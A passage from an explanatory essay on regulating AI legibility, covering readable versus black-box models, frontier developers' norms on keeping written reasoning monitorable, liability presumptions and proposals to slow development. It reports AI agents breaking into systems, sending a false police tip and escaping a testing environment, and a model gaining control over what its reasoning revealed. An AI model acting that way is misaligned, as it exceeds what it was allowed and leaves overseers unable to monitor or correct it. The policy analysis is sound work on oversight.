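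The regulator would also have to decide what counts as equal. If two models disagree on 10% of cases, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy 80% of the time takes about 7,800 test cases. A national lender has many more than that, but a hospital predicting a rare complication may not. When there are too few cases to tell, requiring the company to show that its black box is better would favor readable models, while requiring the regulator to show that a readable model is equal would favor black boxes.

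The third objection is that companies will lose business to foreign rivals. This objection is weak for lending and bail, because a foreign bank that lends to people in Colorado has to follow Colorado's rules, and no defendant can choose a court in another country. It is also weaker against Rudin's rule than against a broader one, because Rudin's rule applies only where a readable model is equally good. A company that followed it would lose little beyond what it spent looking for such a model.

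For the same reason, the rule would not affect today's chatbots, which have no equally good readable alternative. A rule for the most capable models would require developers to give up some performance.

### Voluntary norms for frontier developers

The leading developers have discussed voluntarily keeping their models' written reasoning legible. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, published a brief that draws on that work. It recommended that developers publish tests of monitorability, avoid training models to make their reasoning look nice, and prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought until other methods give similar insight. It added that developers might also reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but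 its reasoning much harder to read.

The norms give developers wide discretion. Two of them apply only when "all else" is equal, and the brief says that other considerations may override its recommendations. It also warns that commercial pressure could end this visibility into models' reasoning. In the example of the two lenders, a norm without a penalty would not change any number in the table, so each lender would still gain $3 million by breaking it. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra later in 2026 showed that monitorability could fall substantially even at a company whose researchers had helped write the original warning.

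Norms can still work if developers who break them lose customers or staff, but that requires outsiders to notice. The brief stops short of recommending that developers publish models' full reasoning, because outside pressure could lead them to clean it up. Without that reasoning, customers would depend on published test scores to tell which model was easier to monitor. Standard tests that every developer ran the same way would therefore help the market more than a general promise to value monitorability.

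Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI formalizes the request to evaluate and report monitorability as a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Developers choose whether to sign the code, which describes one way to comply with the AI Act. A filing could show the AI Office that monitorability was falling, but it wouldn't oblige the developer to stop the decline.

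### Legal proposals for frontier developers

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that advances in capability can't come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize AI, and they want accountability to limit the loss of monitorability. They start from incidents that year in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped from an outside company's testing environment and hacked several companies.

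After an AI agent causes harm, investigators want to know what it was trying to do, and its written reasoning may be the best evidence. If developers could avoid blame because nobody could reconstruct that reasoning, they would have a financial reason to choose opaque designs. Suppose an incident causes $50 million of harm, and victims can prove their case 60% of the time when the reasoning is readable but 20% of the time when it isn't. Switching to an unreadable model cuts the developer's expected payment from $30 million to $10 million. A court or legislature could remove that advantage by presuming the developer at fault when it can't produce readable records. Developers would then have to weigh any capability gained from an unreadable model against the full $50 million.

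Such a presumption would work only if the law also specified which records to keep. Otherwise, a developer could delete the reasoning after a week and claim that it had been readable. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must preserve.

Liability is also a weak deterrent against harm larger than a company can pay for. A developer worth $20 billion loses the same amount whether its model does $20 billion of damage or $2 trillion. For risks of that size, a rule that applies before release makes more sense than compensation afterward.

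Proposals to slow frontier AI development would mostly affect legibility indirectly. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The evaluators could check things that can't be seen from outside the company, such as how much of a model's computation bypasses its written reasoning, and the wait would give them time.

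The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this by perplexity. Since models with lower perplexity tend to need less written reasoning, a limit could help preserve that reasoning. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. That could defeat the purpose, because during reinforcement learning Astra gained more control over what its reasoning revealed. A limit on monitorability itself would be more direct, though developers could train for that test too.

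Foreign competition is a more serious objection here than in lending. A country can require every model sold there to meet a monitorability standard, wherever the developer is based, just as it can require imported cars to have airbags. That protects domestic developers at home but not in other markets. If meeting the standard doubled the computation needed for a task, a foreign rival that ignored it could charge less everywhere else. Governments could reduce the disadvantage by agreeing on a common standard, but they would need access to the models to check compliance. Without an agreement, a government could still apply the standard to the AI systems it buys, since it can decide to pay the extra cost.
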